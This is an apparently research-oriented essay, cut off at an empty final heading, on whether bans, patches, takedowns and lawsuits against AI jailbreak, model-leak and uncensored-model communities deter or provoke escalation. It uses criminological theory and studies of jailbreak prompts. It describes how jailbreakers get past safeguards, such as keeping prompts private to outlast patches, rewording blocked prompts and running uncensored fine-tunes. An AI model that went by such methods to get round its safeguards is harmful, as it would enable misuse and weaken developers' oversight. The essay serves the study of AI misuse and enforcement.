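# Do crackdowns on AI jailbreak and model-leak communities deter or provoke escalation?

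## The communities, the crackdowns and what counts as escalation

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware, and many add filters that check prompts and responses. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have gathered online to get around these safeguards and share what works. Other groups share model files leaked from developers, or publish altered models that rarely refuse anything. Companies, platforms and governments have responded with technical fixes, bans, legal notices and lawsuits. In June 2026, a US government order over one reported bypass led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Such actions remove particular prompts, files and accounts, but it is harder to establish whether people then give up, carry on elsewhere, or push harder because somebody tried to stop them.

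### Three kinds of community

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. About 79% of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Far more people read jailbreaks than write them. One Reddit forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). A forum ban therefore mostly affects readers and one-time posters, who may react differently from the few people who keep refining jailbreaks.

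Members of leak communities look for model weights that a developer kept private or shared with a limited group, and they pass on copies, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer. Leaked code spreads in much the same way, as the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code did.

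Makers of uncensored models need no leak, because they start from an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. An uncensored fine-tune is a copy of such a model that somebody has altered, by further training or by editing, so that it rarely refuses. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), at least 1,055 accounts published 3,471 original uncensored models between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Another, mostly separate, group of about a thousand accounts compresses these models so that they run on home computers and uploads them again. 10a Labs counted 8,164 such copies, or about 2.4 per original. (An AI model sorted the uploads and nobody checked its work by hand, so the counts are approximate.)

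The difference in material matters a great deal for enforcement. Developers run models like ChatGPT on their own servers, so a jailbreak for one works only until the developer closes the gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. When Shen and colleagues tried the jailbreaks they had collected on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time.

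A downloaded weights file keeps working indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes in its November 2025 update that the developer can neither patch the file nor see what its holder does with it. Deleting the original upload does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. One account with 936 compressed uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and 10a Labs reports, without giving a count, that copies of those models persist elsewhere. Enforcement against weights can still make a file harder to find and discourage new uploads.

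### Who enforces, and who pays

A crackdown here means visible enforcement against a community or its members. Two of the measures below fall outside that definition, but they affect the same activity at the same time, so their effects are easy to confuse with a crackdown's.

| Measure | Who applies it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The developer | Ordinary users, when the new filter blocks harmless requests |
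| Account ban | The developer | The account holder, who may be a researcher |
| Forum ban | The platform | Every member, including those who only read |
| Takedown notice | A copyright owner, through the host | The uploader |
| Removal or refusal of service | Hosting sites and payment firms | Makers, sellers and their customers |
| Lawsuit or arrest | Companies, police and prosecutors | A few named people |
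| Order against a developer | A government | The developer and all its customers |

Patching means changing a model or its filters so that a known jailbreak stops working. If jailbreaking falls after a patch, the most likely reason is that the prompts fail. This differs from deterrence, in which people refrain because they fear a penalty, since a patch punishes nobody. Patching does have a drawback. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks one particular jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

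Account bans are common, but the published totals reveal little about jailbreakers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 and 398,000 appeals, about one in ten of which succeeded. Those figures cover every kind of violation, including using the service from an unsupported country. Bans also threaten people developers might want to keep. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs breaches the developers' usage policies even when the person intends to report the flaw.

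Social platforms have their own rules, though it is a little unclear whether those of X (formerly Twitter) explicitly forbid jailbreaking. PiunikaWeb reported that the terms in force from January 2026 do, but X's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services".

Takedown notices are based on the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects websites from damages over what their users upload if the sites cooperate with copyright owners. Under the procedure described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the owner sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and the copy's location. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the uploader. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, with a name, an address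 and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court by then. Hosts don't have to comply with a notice, but one that refuses risks losing its protection from damages.

The takedown procedure suits leaked code better than jailbreaks written by users. Only a copyright owner or its agent may send a notice, and a developer does not own a jailbreak that a user wrote. The owner of leaked code still has to locate the copies before sending notices. An anonymous uploader must give up anonymity to file a counter-notice, so a file that stays down may mean only that the uploader did not want to be identified.

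Hosts can also act under their own rules, without a legal notice, and can choose measures milder than removal. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face. The site had flagged 16.5% of them under its content policy, labeling their pages "not for all audiences". Payment firms can cut off a seller's income but have no leverage over people who give files away. Few people face lawsuits or arrest, but the consequences for them are severe, so the effect on a community depends mainly on how its other members interpret the news.

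The June 2026 order differs from the other cases because it penalised a developer for a weakness that others had found. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and have it identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would suspend both models for all customers, and later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It also argued that other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI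 also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Jailbreakers lost access to Fable 5 along with everybody else, so the episode is a poor test of whether penalties deter them.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about whether a crackdown worked are often measuring different things.

- **Circulation** is how widely the forbidden material is available and used. Researchers count copies, downloads, posts or users, and these need not move together: a host can delete hundreds of rarely used models without much effect on downloads.
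- **The number of participants** is how many people take part. After a ban, talk of moving is a bad guide to this. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), a study of Reddit bans and the rival site Voat, keeps discussion of migration apart from evidence that identifiable users migrated.
- **Seriousness** is how harmful the remaining members' activity is. For jailbreaks, Anthropic has proposed scoring how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it opens up, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can obtain it. A forum that swaps a thousand rude jokes for one method that scores high on all of these has become quieter and more dangerous.
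- **Visibility** is how much outsiders can see. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another to keep jailbreaks off public platforms to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to travel from Discord to Reddit. If a ban pushes people into private channels, public posts will fall whether or not the activity does. Developers may also learn of new jailbreaks later.

Escalation can mean defiance or backfire. Defiance occurs when enforcement itself causes more of the forbidden act, or more serious forms of it. Backfire occurs when an attempt to suppress material causes a net rise in its circulation. Displacement, where the same activity continues in another place, form or group, is neither, although it can look like escalation to whoever runs the place where the newcomers arrive.

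A case from outside AI shows that a crackdown can reduce circulation and participation while increasing seriousness. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting there, and many moved to a website that the moderators had prepared. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared the 120 days before with the 120 days after. Daily posts fell by about 55% of their earlier average and daily active users by about 65%. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as leftists, the share that software rated as highly toxic jumped by 42% from a low base, then drifted down. A second community, r/Incels, also shrank after its ban but showed no significant change in toxicity, so a crackdown won't necessarily produce both effects.

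A community's averages can rise after a ban simply because of who stays. On the new Trump site, posts per user rose by about 31%, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who used the same name on both sites typically posted less than before. The move had filtered out casual members and left the heavy posters, so the higher average doesn't show that the ban had fired up those who stayed. The same filter would raise the average seriousness of a jailbreak forum after a ban even if no member had changed.

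### The counterfactual problem

To learn what a crackdown caused, one has to compare what happened afterwards with what would have happened without it, and nobody observes that second course of events. The usual substitute is a natural experiment, a study that uses a real event and an unaffected comparison group. The simplest version takes the change in the group that faced the ban and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period:

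effect = (banned group after − banned group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Subtracting the change in a comparison group can greatly alter the estimated effect of a ban. In June 2020 Reddit banned around 2,000 forums. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) followed regular commenters from 15 of these forums and, for comparison, regular commenters from three large forums that stayed open. Over the next seven months, the first group's comments on the rest of Reddit fell by 32%, while the comparison group's comments fell by 28%. But 15.6% of the users from banned forums left Reddit, compared with 1.8% of the comparison group. These raw totals suggest that the ban drove people out and that most of the drop in comments would probably have happened anyway.

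All of this assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ban, which may not hold if outside events affect them differently. In the study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, activity on the new Trump site rose in the later weeks, during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The rise disappeared when the researchers excluded those weeks. A careless reader could have mistaken it for a backlash against the ban.

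In AI, outside events are frequent, and the main one is the release of new models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Prompter posted a working jailbreak about four hours later, VentureBeat reported. In 2023 the length of jailbreak prompts, a rough sign of effort, peaked in the three months when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. New tools matter too. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until a program that automated most of the work appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month after that. If Hugging Face had banned a few prominent makers that November, the increase would have looked like a reaction to the bans.

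Communities also move and fade for reasons unrelated to crackdowns. Most new jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection came from Reddit and Discord until September 2023, when prompt-sharing websites began to supply more than three quarters of them. The researchers attribute this shift to the rise of those websites, with no ban involved, though on a chart it would look like displacement caused by a crackdown. One popular jailbreak site stopped updating after May 2023.

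A good comparison for a banned jailbreak forum would be another forum that faces the same model releases but takes in none of the banned forum's members. Such a forum is hard to find because displaced members are most likely to move to the forums most similar in subject. Their arrival enlarges the comparison group, which makes the ban look more effective than it was.

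## What theories of deterrence and defiance predict

Because good comparison groups are rare, it helps to know beforehand what each theory of a crackdown's effects predicts. Economists, criminologists and psychologists have proposed several. Most were developed with burglars or disobedient citizens in mind rather than jailbreak forums, and they differ on whether penalties deter people or provoke them.

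### Penalties as a price

The standard economic account comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Lawbreakers need no unusual character for this, only different benefits and costs. If an offence brings a gain Y, and with probability p a penalty that feels like losing f, its expected utility is

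EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the person puts on each outcome. For somebody who neither seeks nor avoids risk this reduces to Y − p × f. The offence is worth committing if its benefit exceeds the probability of a penalty times its size, by more than the person's next best option is worth. Becker counts "psychic" income as part of Y, so the formula also covers people who jailbreak for fun or status.

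Suppose an evening of jailbreaking is worth $5 to an enthusiast, who has a 5% chance of losing an account worth $20. The expected penalty is $1, so the enthusiast carries on. A mildly curious reader who values the same evening at 50 cents stays away. The same penalty can therefore deter a community's casual members but not its enthusiasts, even if nobody acts out of defiance.

Research on crime mostly suggests that the probability of punishment (p) deters more than its severity (f), although doubling either has the same effect in the simple version of the formula. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly held this view, and added that no prominent theory explained it. (His formula produces that result only for people who enjoy risk.) Nagin's later research review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being apprehended deters people, rather than the severity of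 what follows. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) puts it more strongly, calling certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", but it summarises an essay by Nagin and so adds no independent evidence. A review from the research firm NSI (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, and notes that people's estimates of their risk often, though not always, affect how much they break rules.

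By this reasoning, one spectacular lawsuit is unlikely to deter a community, because it combines a very severe punishment (f) with a tiny probability of being punished (p). Account bans can be frequent and quick, but if a banned user needs only a new email address to return, f is close to zero and a high p will not help much. Patching instead lowers Y, the gain from breaking the rules.

### Reactance and defiance

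In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed an explanation for why people sometimes do something because it was forbidden, a motive Becker's formula leaves out. Brehm argued that when a freedom people believe they have is threatened or removed, they become motivated to restore it, especially if they value it highly. The most direct way to restore it is to do the forbidden thing, which may also seem more attractive once it is forbidden.

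People experience reactance only over freedoms they expected to have. Users lose such a freedom when a model starts refusing requests it answered last week, but not when it has always refused them. The theory therefore predicts the strongest reactions to sudden new restrictions and to the closure of long-standing forums. Reactance doesn't require punishment, so a patch could provoke it without being able to deter anyone.

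Defiance theory is specifically about punishment. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, started from the finding that legal punishment sometimes reduces later crime, sometimes increases it and sometimes does nothing, depending on the offender, the offence and the setting. The theory gives four conditions under which punishment provokes more offending:

- The offender sees the sanction as unfair, because it is excessive or undeserved or because the people imposing it are disrespectful.
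- The offender has weak ties to whoever imposes it, or to the community they represent.
- The offender takes the sanction as a rejection of them as a person rather than of what they did.
- The offender feels shame but refuses to acknowledge it, and turns it into pride and anger.

Some AI crackdowns plausibly meet the first two conditions. A researcher who loses an account while looking for a flaw to report has an obvious grievance, and pseudonymous forum members owe a software company little loyalty. The shame condition fits less well. Someone who regards jailbreaking as a harmless puzzle may feel no shame to suppress, in which case an angry response to a ban would look more like Brehm's reactance than Sherman's defiance. If perceived unfairness drives the reaction, warnings, explanations and a working appeal should reduce it even when the penalty stays the same. These measures won't help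 much if people are reacting to the loss of freedom.

Sherman also allows for defiance and deterrence to cancel out. If a community's total output stays flat after a ban, that total alone can't show whether members ignored the ban or whether some gave up while others increased their efforts.

Researchers disagree about how often punishment provokes more defiance than deterrence. The criminologist Braithwaite (2018) holds that it does so under most conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the more favourable reviews of deterrence. Part of the disagreement may be about whether to consider the behaviour of the person punished or of other people. Braithwaite accepts that punishing someone who will not be deterred might still slightly strengthen the deterrence of others. A ban could therefore make a jailbreaker more stubborn while discouraging some onlookers.

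### Moving elsewhere, or stopping elsewhere too

People who face enforcement in one place can also move to another. This follows from Becker's account, in which the number of offences of one kind depends partly on the risks and penalties attached to the alternatives. Becker cites evidence that offenders do switch. Displacement should be greatest where the alternative is easy to reach and almost as good. Members of a Reddit forum who already use Discord, for example, can move there in a few clicks.

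One can express the amount of displacement as a ratio:

d = activity gained elsewhere ÷ activity lost at the target

If a banned forum loses 1,000 posts a week and other forums gain 400 because of the ban, the ratio of posts gained to posts lost, d, is 0.4 and the net reduction is 600. If d is 1, the ban has only moved the activity, and if d is above 1, total activity has grown. Evidence that some members moved therefore doesn't show that a ban failed.

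The ratio can also be negative, when activity falls in places that nobody targeted. Criminologists call this the diffusion of benefits. It can happen because people overestimate how far enforcement reaches, as when moderators see another forum closed and clean up their own. It can also happen because other communities relied on the target for material. Jailbreaks have spread from Discord to Reddit, so closing a productive Discord server could leave Reddit users with fewer to post. In either case, a researcher who used the neighbouring forum as an unaffected comparison group would underestimate the ban's effect.

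### The Streisand effect

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman for $50 million because an aerial picture of her Malibu house was among the thousands he had put online to document the California coast. In the three and a half months before the suit, people had used the site's download interface 14,418 times, but only six times for this picture, two of them by Streisand's lawyers, according to court filings quoted in Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023). *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that more than 420,000 downloads followed within a month. The court dismissed the case and Streisand paid Adelman's legal fees. Mike Masnick of Techdirt coined the term "Streisand effect" in January 2005, when writing about a different legal threat.

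The rise from six to 420,000 is real, but the two figures slightly overstate it. Techdirt describes the later figure as nearly half a million views, which aren't comparable to uses of a download interface. Adelman told Greenlee, who interviewed him for the *Tacoma Daily Index*, that in some months before the suit perhaps nine to 15 people had looked at the picture, and that the site got over 100,000 hits on the day the news broke. The increase was enormous by any of these counts, partly because almost nobody had wanted the picture before the suit.

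*Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three reasons why an attempt at suppression might attract people: censorship is interesting in itself, it signals that the material is worth having, and it offends people, who then oppose it. The signal could matter a lot for jailbreaks. Most prompts posted as jailbreaks work badly, and a company's urgent effort to remove one is a good indication that it works.

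Jansen and Martin ask why most censorship provokes no such reaction. They identify five tactics that censors use to limit outrage: hiding the censorship, discrediting the target, interpreting events favourably, going through official channels that look fair, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. Censorship backfires when these tactics fail, and usually only with media exposure. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a British injunction so broad that newspapers could not report its existence. *The Guardian* reported that it had been gagged, Twitter users worked out the details overnight, and the company gave up by midday. By contrast, a 1996 book exposing the Echelon surveillance system reached only a small audience, and most of the public remained unaware of the system until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

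The account is better at explaining a backfire afterwards than at predicting one, because outrage is the main sign that the tactics have failed. But its emphasis on exposure implies that a takedown notice seen only by the host and uploader should rarely backfire. A backfire should be much more likely after a lawsuit that makes the news, or after legal letters that a community can post and mock, as happened with a leaked copy-protection key in 2007.

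### A measured case: Instagram in China

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, measured how users responded by sampling public posts tagged with a mainland location. Anyone still posting from the mainland after the block must have been using a virtual private network (VPN), a tool that routes traffic through a computer abroad.

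The block cut the number of daily Instagram users in the sample by 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376. But many of the remaining users had to learn how to get around the government's filter. One VPN app went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in a day. New Twitter accounts in China rose by more than 600%, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

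Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and say it was neither reactance nor a Streisand effect. Interest in Instagram did not grow. Its heavier users wanted to keep up a habit, and the tool they acquired to do so also gave them access to other blocked sites. Nearly 80% of the accounts that new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Only 1% of the newcomers' first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users, though within a day or so the newcomers mentioned it about as often.

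The timing in 2014 suggests that the block, rather than the protests, sent people looking for uncensored news. A crisis can also have this effect. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic increased evasion too. In 2014, however, Twitter use on the mainland barely changed during the first days of protest and rose sharply on the day of the block, while Hong Kong, which had the protests but no block, saw no such jump. The estimate that 8 to 16 million people were involved is much less certain, because it relies on the small minority of users who share their location.

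Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a restriction is sudden, the blocked thing has no good substitute, and evading the block carries little risk of punishment. All three conditions could hold if a company abruptly removed an ability from a popular AI model. Even if few were angry, users who only wanted to continue a story or a coding project might install an uncensored fine-tune on their own computers, and would then have a model that also answers far more dangerous requests.

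The same study contains strong evidence that modest obstacles usually deter people. Before the Instagram block, about 0.026% of mainland internet users tweeted on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, about 65 times the mainland rate. VPNs were available and the government did not punish people for using them, but most people didn't bother to use one. An Open Technology Fund article makes the same point about the Instagram users, who could have installed a VPN earlier but did so only when they lost something they were used to.

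### Why famous backfires mislead

The Trafigura and Streisand cases are famous because suppression failed, while the most successful censorship goes unnoticed. Jansen and Martin warn that studying only failed suppression leaves no control group, and that in everyday life the powerful side usually wins.

The resulting bias can be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies carry out 1,000 takedowns and ten backfire. The news covers all ten, along with ten of the 990 that did not backfire. Anyone who collects cases from the news will find 20 takedowns and conclude that half backfire, when the true rate is 1%. Enforcers create the opposite bias when they announce the sites they closed and never mention the ones that reopened. A fair estimate has to start from a list of all takedowns, whatever their outcome.

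### How much publicity it takes

Whether a takedown backfires depends on how much it removes as well as on how much attention it attracts. Suppose a takedown removes a share r of the copies, and the publicity multiplies copying from those that remain by (1 + a). Circulation afterwards, as a multiple of what it would have been, is

(1 − r) × (1 + a)

and it rises only if this is above 1, which means that a must exceed r ÷ (1 − r).

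| Share of copies removed | Copying must rise to more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | its existing level |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A takedown that removes 90% of copies can still halve circulation even if the publicity increases copying fivefold. Streisand's lawsuit left the picture online, so any publicity was bound to increase its circulation.

The formula is only a rough guide, because r and a are not independent. A campaign aggressive enough to reach every host is also more likely to make the news. The two may also change at different speeds. If attention fades within a week, a takedown can look like a failure on the third day and a success after a month. If deleted copies gradually return, the reverse can happen. For model weights, it matters a great deal what r counts. A notice may remove 90% of the pages that offer a leaked file but none of the copies already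 on people's computers. The first figure matters for newcomers looking for the file, and the second for those who already have it.

### One crackdown, two verdicts

Even with perfect data on posts, people could still disagree about whether a crackdown deterred a community or provoked it. In a hypothetical forum, 900 casual members each post once a month and 100 committed members each post five times. A crackdown frightens off every casual member and angers the committed ones into doubling their output. The numbers are hypothetical too, though most accounts in the largest collection of early jailbreaks did share only one.

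| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by casual members | 900 | 0 |
| Posts by committed members | 500 | 1,000 |
| All posts | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Active members | 1,000 | 100 |
| Posts per active member | 1.4 | 10 |

The company can correctly say that posts fell by 29% and membership by 90%, but its critics are also right that the people who matter most are now twice as active. Posts per active member rose sevenfold mostly because casual members left, as happened on the new Trump site.

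Which verdict is more useful depends on what the posts contain. If a committed member's post does w times as much harm as a casual member's, total harm goes from 900 + 500w to 1,000w, which is an increase if w is above 1.8. It could easily be that high if casual members were reposting old prompts and committed members were inventing new ones, but this is very unlikely if both groups were mostly making chatbots swear.

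### What the data would have to show

The theories overlap in the totals they predict, but they differ about who changes their behaviour and when.

| Explanation | What should happen after a crackdown |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | People who were not themselves punished also cut back, more so where the risk of being caught seems higher, and return if enforcement lapses |
| Reactance | People who lost something they were used to do more of it, even if nobody punished them |
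| Defiance | Punished people do more than similar people who escaped punishment, especially if they thought the penalty unfair |
| Displacement | The same people continue elsewhere, and activity there rises by a similar amount |
| Diffusion of benefits | Activity also falls in places that nobody targeted |
| Streisand effect | Newcomers arrive after news coverage, and quiet removals attract few |
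| Gateway effect | Fewer people use the blocked material, but those who persist acquire tools that lead them to other forbidden material |

Tracking individual accounts before and after a ban would separate defiance from the Streisand effect, because defiance would increase activity among existing members, while the Streisand effect would bring in new ones. Comparing publicised takedowns with quiet ones of similar material would show how much news coverage contributes to the extra activity. Deterrence is easiest to isolate when only the threat changes, as in experiments that show a warning banner to some computer intruders and not to others. A ban or a patch changes several things at once, so a fall in activity after either is consistent with nearly every row of the table until researchers find out where the users went.

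## Measurements of jailbreaks before and after patches

A patch is easier to study than a ban, because researchers can run the same prompts on a model before and after it. It is harder to find out what people do once their prompts stop working. The available evidence comes from records of what users typed and posted, mostly in 2023, and from professional testers who time how long they take to break newer models.

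### Old prompts on newer models

Shen and colleagues took their 1,405 jailbreaks from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums and six Discord servers. They identified jailbreaks mostly by the labels users had attached to their own posts. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks. Grouping prompts with similar wording produced 131 clusters. About 91% of these contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters lasted 42 days on average and involved only two accounts. The 11 largest clusters lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. The researchers think the largest clusters may have lasted and spread because people pass on and adapt the jailbreaks that work.

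Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later.

To measure how well the prompts worked after patches, the researchers tested 55 from the largest clusters and 129 from the others on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that most of the website jailbreaks targeted. The figures below are the share of forbidden questions that the model answered.

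| Version | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Other clusters, average | Other clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The figures in the first column are high because the questions covered everything OpenAI's policy restricted, including legal advice and political campaigning, which the model usually helped with anyway. The March version answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

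By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a well-known jailbreak added than one asked plainly. It even refused simple arithmetic questions when they came with an old jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which apparently detected the jailbreaks rather than the harmful requests.

A safeguard like that stops people who copy prompts but is much weaker against people who can reword them. When the researchers reworded the blocked prompts, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and they typically needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

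The date when a jailbreak was last seen doesn't reliably show when a patch stopped it from working. The oldest large cluster was last seen on 11 October 2023, and the researchers suggest continued patching may have ended it. But six of the 11 large clusters had disappeared before OpenAI released the November version, even though the June version had barely reduced their success. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT in ways that the tested versions don't capture, or users may have lost interest. The other five clusters were still appearing after the November release, one of them six weeks later, even though most such prompts had stopped working by then.

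The growing length of jailbreak prompts is also weak evidence of escalation. Length peaked in three months of 2023, including June, when the old prompts still worked almost as well as before. Longer prompts were not significantly more successful than shorter ones.

### Prompts that users kept private

The cluster that took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit also took 109 days to reach websites, apparently because Discord users had asked one another to keep it private.

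Enforcement causes this secrecy. Posting a jailbreak publicly lets the developer test and block it, so anyone who wants to keep using it has a reason to hide it. If developers never patched jailbreaks or banned users, people would have little to lose by sharing them.

A count of public posts misses jailbreak prompts while they are shared only on Discord, so they look new when they reach Reddit. If a company announced a round of bans that week, a researcher could easily mistake a four-month-old jailbreak for a reaction to the announcement.

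Secrecy does reduce circulation, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people use a jailbreak posted on Reddit for two weeks before it is patched, while 20 people use a private one for five months. The public jailbreak gets 140,000 person-days of use and the private one about 3,000. The private jailbreak is worse only if its 20 users are far more dangerous than the typical Reddit reader, or if the developer badly needed to know about the flaw.

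Shen and colleagues saw these requests for secrecy only because they read the Discord servers as well as public forums. They found the servers through a public directory, so their data would also miss groups that avoid publicity altogether. Two of the three prompts that survived the November patch intact came from Discord. That fits the idea that secrecy helps jailbreaks survive patches, but three prompts are far too few to establish it.

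### Two million conversations

Only a minority of users post their prompts. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) instead studied what people typed to chatbots. They combined six public datasets containing 2,224,629 conversations. Most conversations came from general users, but two datasets came from contests at the hacker convention DEF CON, where participants tried to make models misbehave.

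Software scored each side of every conversation for toxicity, meaning abusive or otherwise offensive language, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user did. They found 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. They then analysed a sample of 103,981 conversations, with up to 10,000 of each type from each dataset.

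If users and developers were in an arms race, jailbreaks would probably be more complex than ordinary chats and grow more complex over time. The researchers used 12 measures of complexity. Some were simple, such as length, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary. Others measured how much the text could be compressed, how well a small language model could predict it, how many things a reader had to keep in mind, and how closely each message followed from the last.

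To compare two groups, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the score of a random item from the first group and Y the score of a random item from the second. A δ of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a δ of 1 means every item in the first group outscores every item in the second. The researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. With so much data, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the size of the difference is what matters.

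Across 36 comparisons of successful jailbreaks, failed ones and normal conversations, the average δ was 0.016. Only three comparisons exceeded the threshold, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest was for length, at 0.20, which means a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. The two DEF CON contests differed from each other more than jailbreaks differed from normal conversations. No measure followed a power law, a distribution in which a few extreme cases are far larger than the rest.

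Creo and colleagues measured changes over time in WildChat, the one of the six datasets that records conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The toxicity and complexity of users' prompts stayed about the same from month to month. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 (δ = −0.22) and stayed that way, apart from a negligible rise in the final month. The researchers attribute both changes to model updates. They conclude that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while safeguards improve, and that the popular picture of an escalating arms race is wrong.

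### How far the finding goes

Brehm's theory of reactance predicts that users will push back when a model starts refusing more, but WildChat's users showed no sign of this on average. After June 2023, they didn't become more abusive or write more elaborate messages. They didn't become more polite either, so there is no sign of deterrence.

Toxicity is a poor way to identify jailbreaks. Under this definition, a polite conversation in which someone obtains instructions for a weapon would count as normal, while swearing at a chatbot until it swears back would count as a successful jailbreak. The researchers chose the definition because intent is hard to measure, which is fair, but they are comparing rude conversations with polite ones and could miss most of the jailbreaks that worry governments.

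Complexity is also an imperfect measure of ingenuity. A short, plain message may take weeks of experiments to develop, and a user who pastes in someone else's elaborate prompt hasn't become more sophisticated. The averages could also hide escalation by a small group of experts. If one user in a hundred put in ten times the effort after a patch, a comparison of typical users would hardly change.

The time series covers only one dataset and two families of models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. It could not show whether people switched to another chatbot after meeting more refusals. Creo and colleagues call the situation "a fragile equilibrium" and warn that researchers could upset it by publishing jailbreaks more advanced than anything users invent.

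Replies to WildChat users became less toxic in June 2023, yet the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected worked almost as well on that month's version of GPT-3.5 as before. Perhaps the June update mainly stopped people who simply asked for offensive material, and did little about people who used a tested jailbreak. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies measure different things.

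### Hours of expert work

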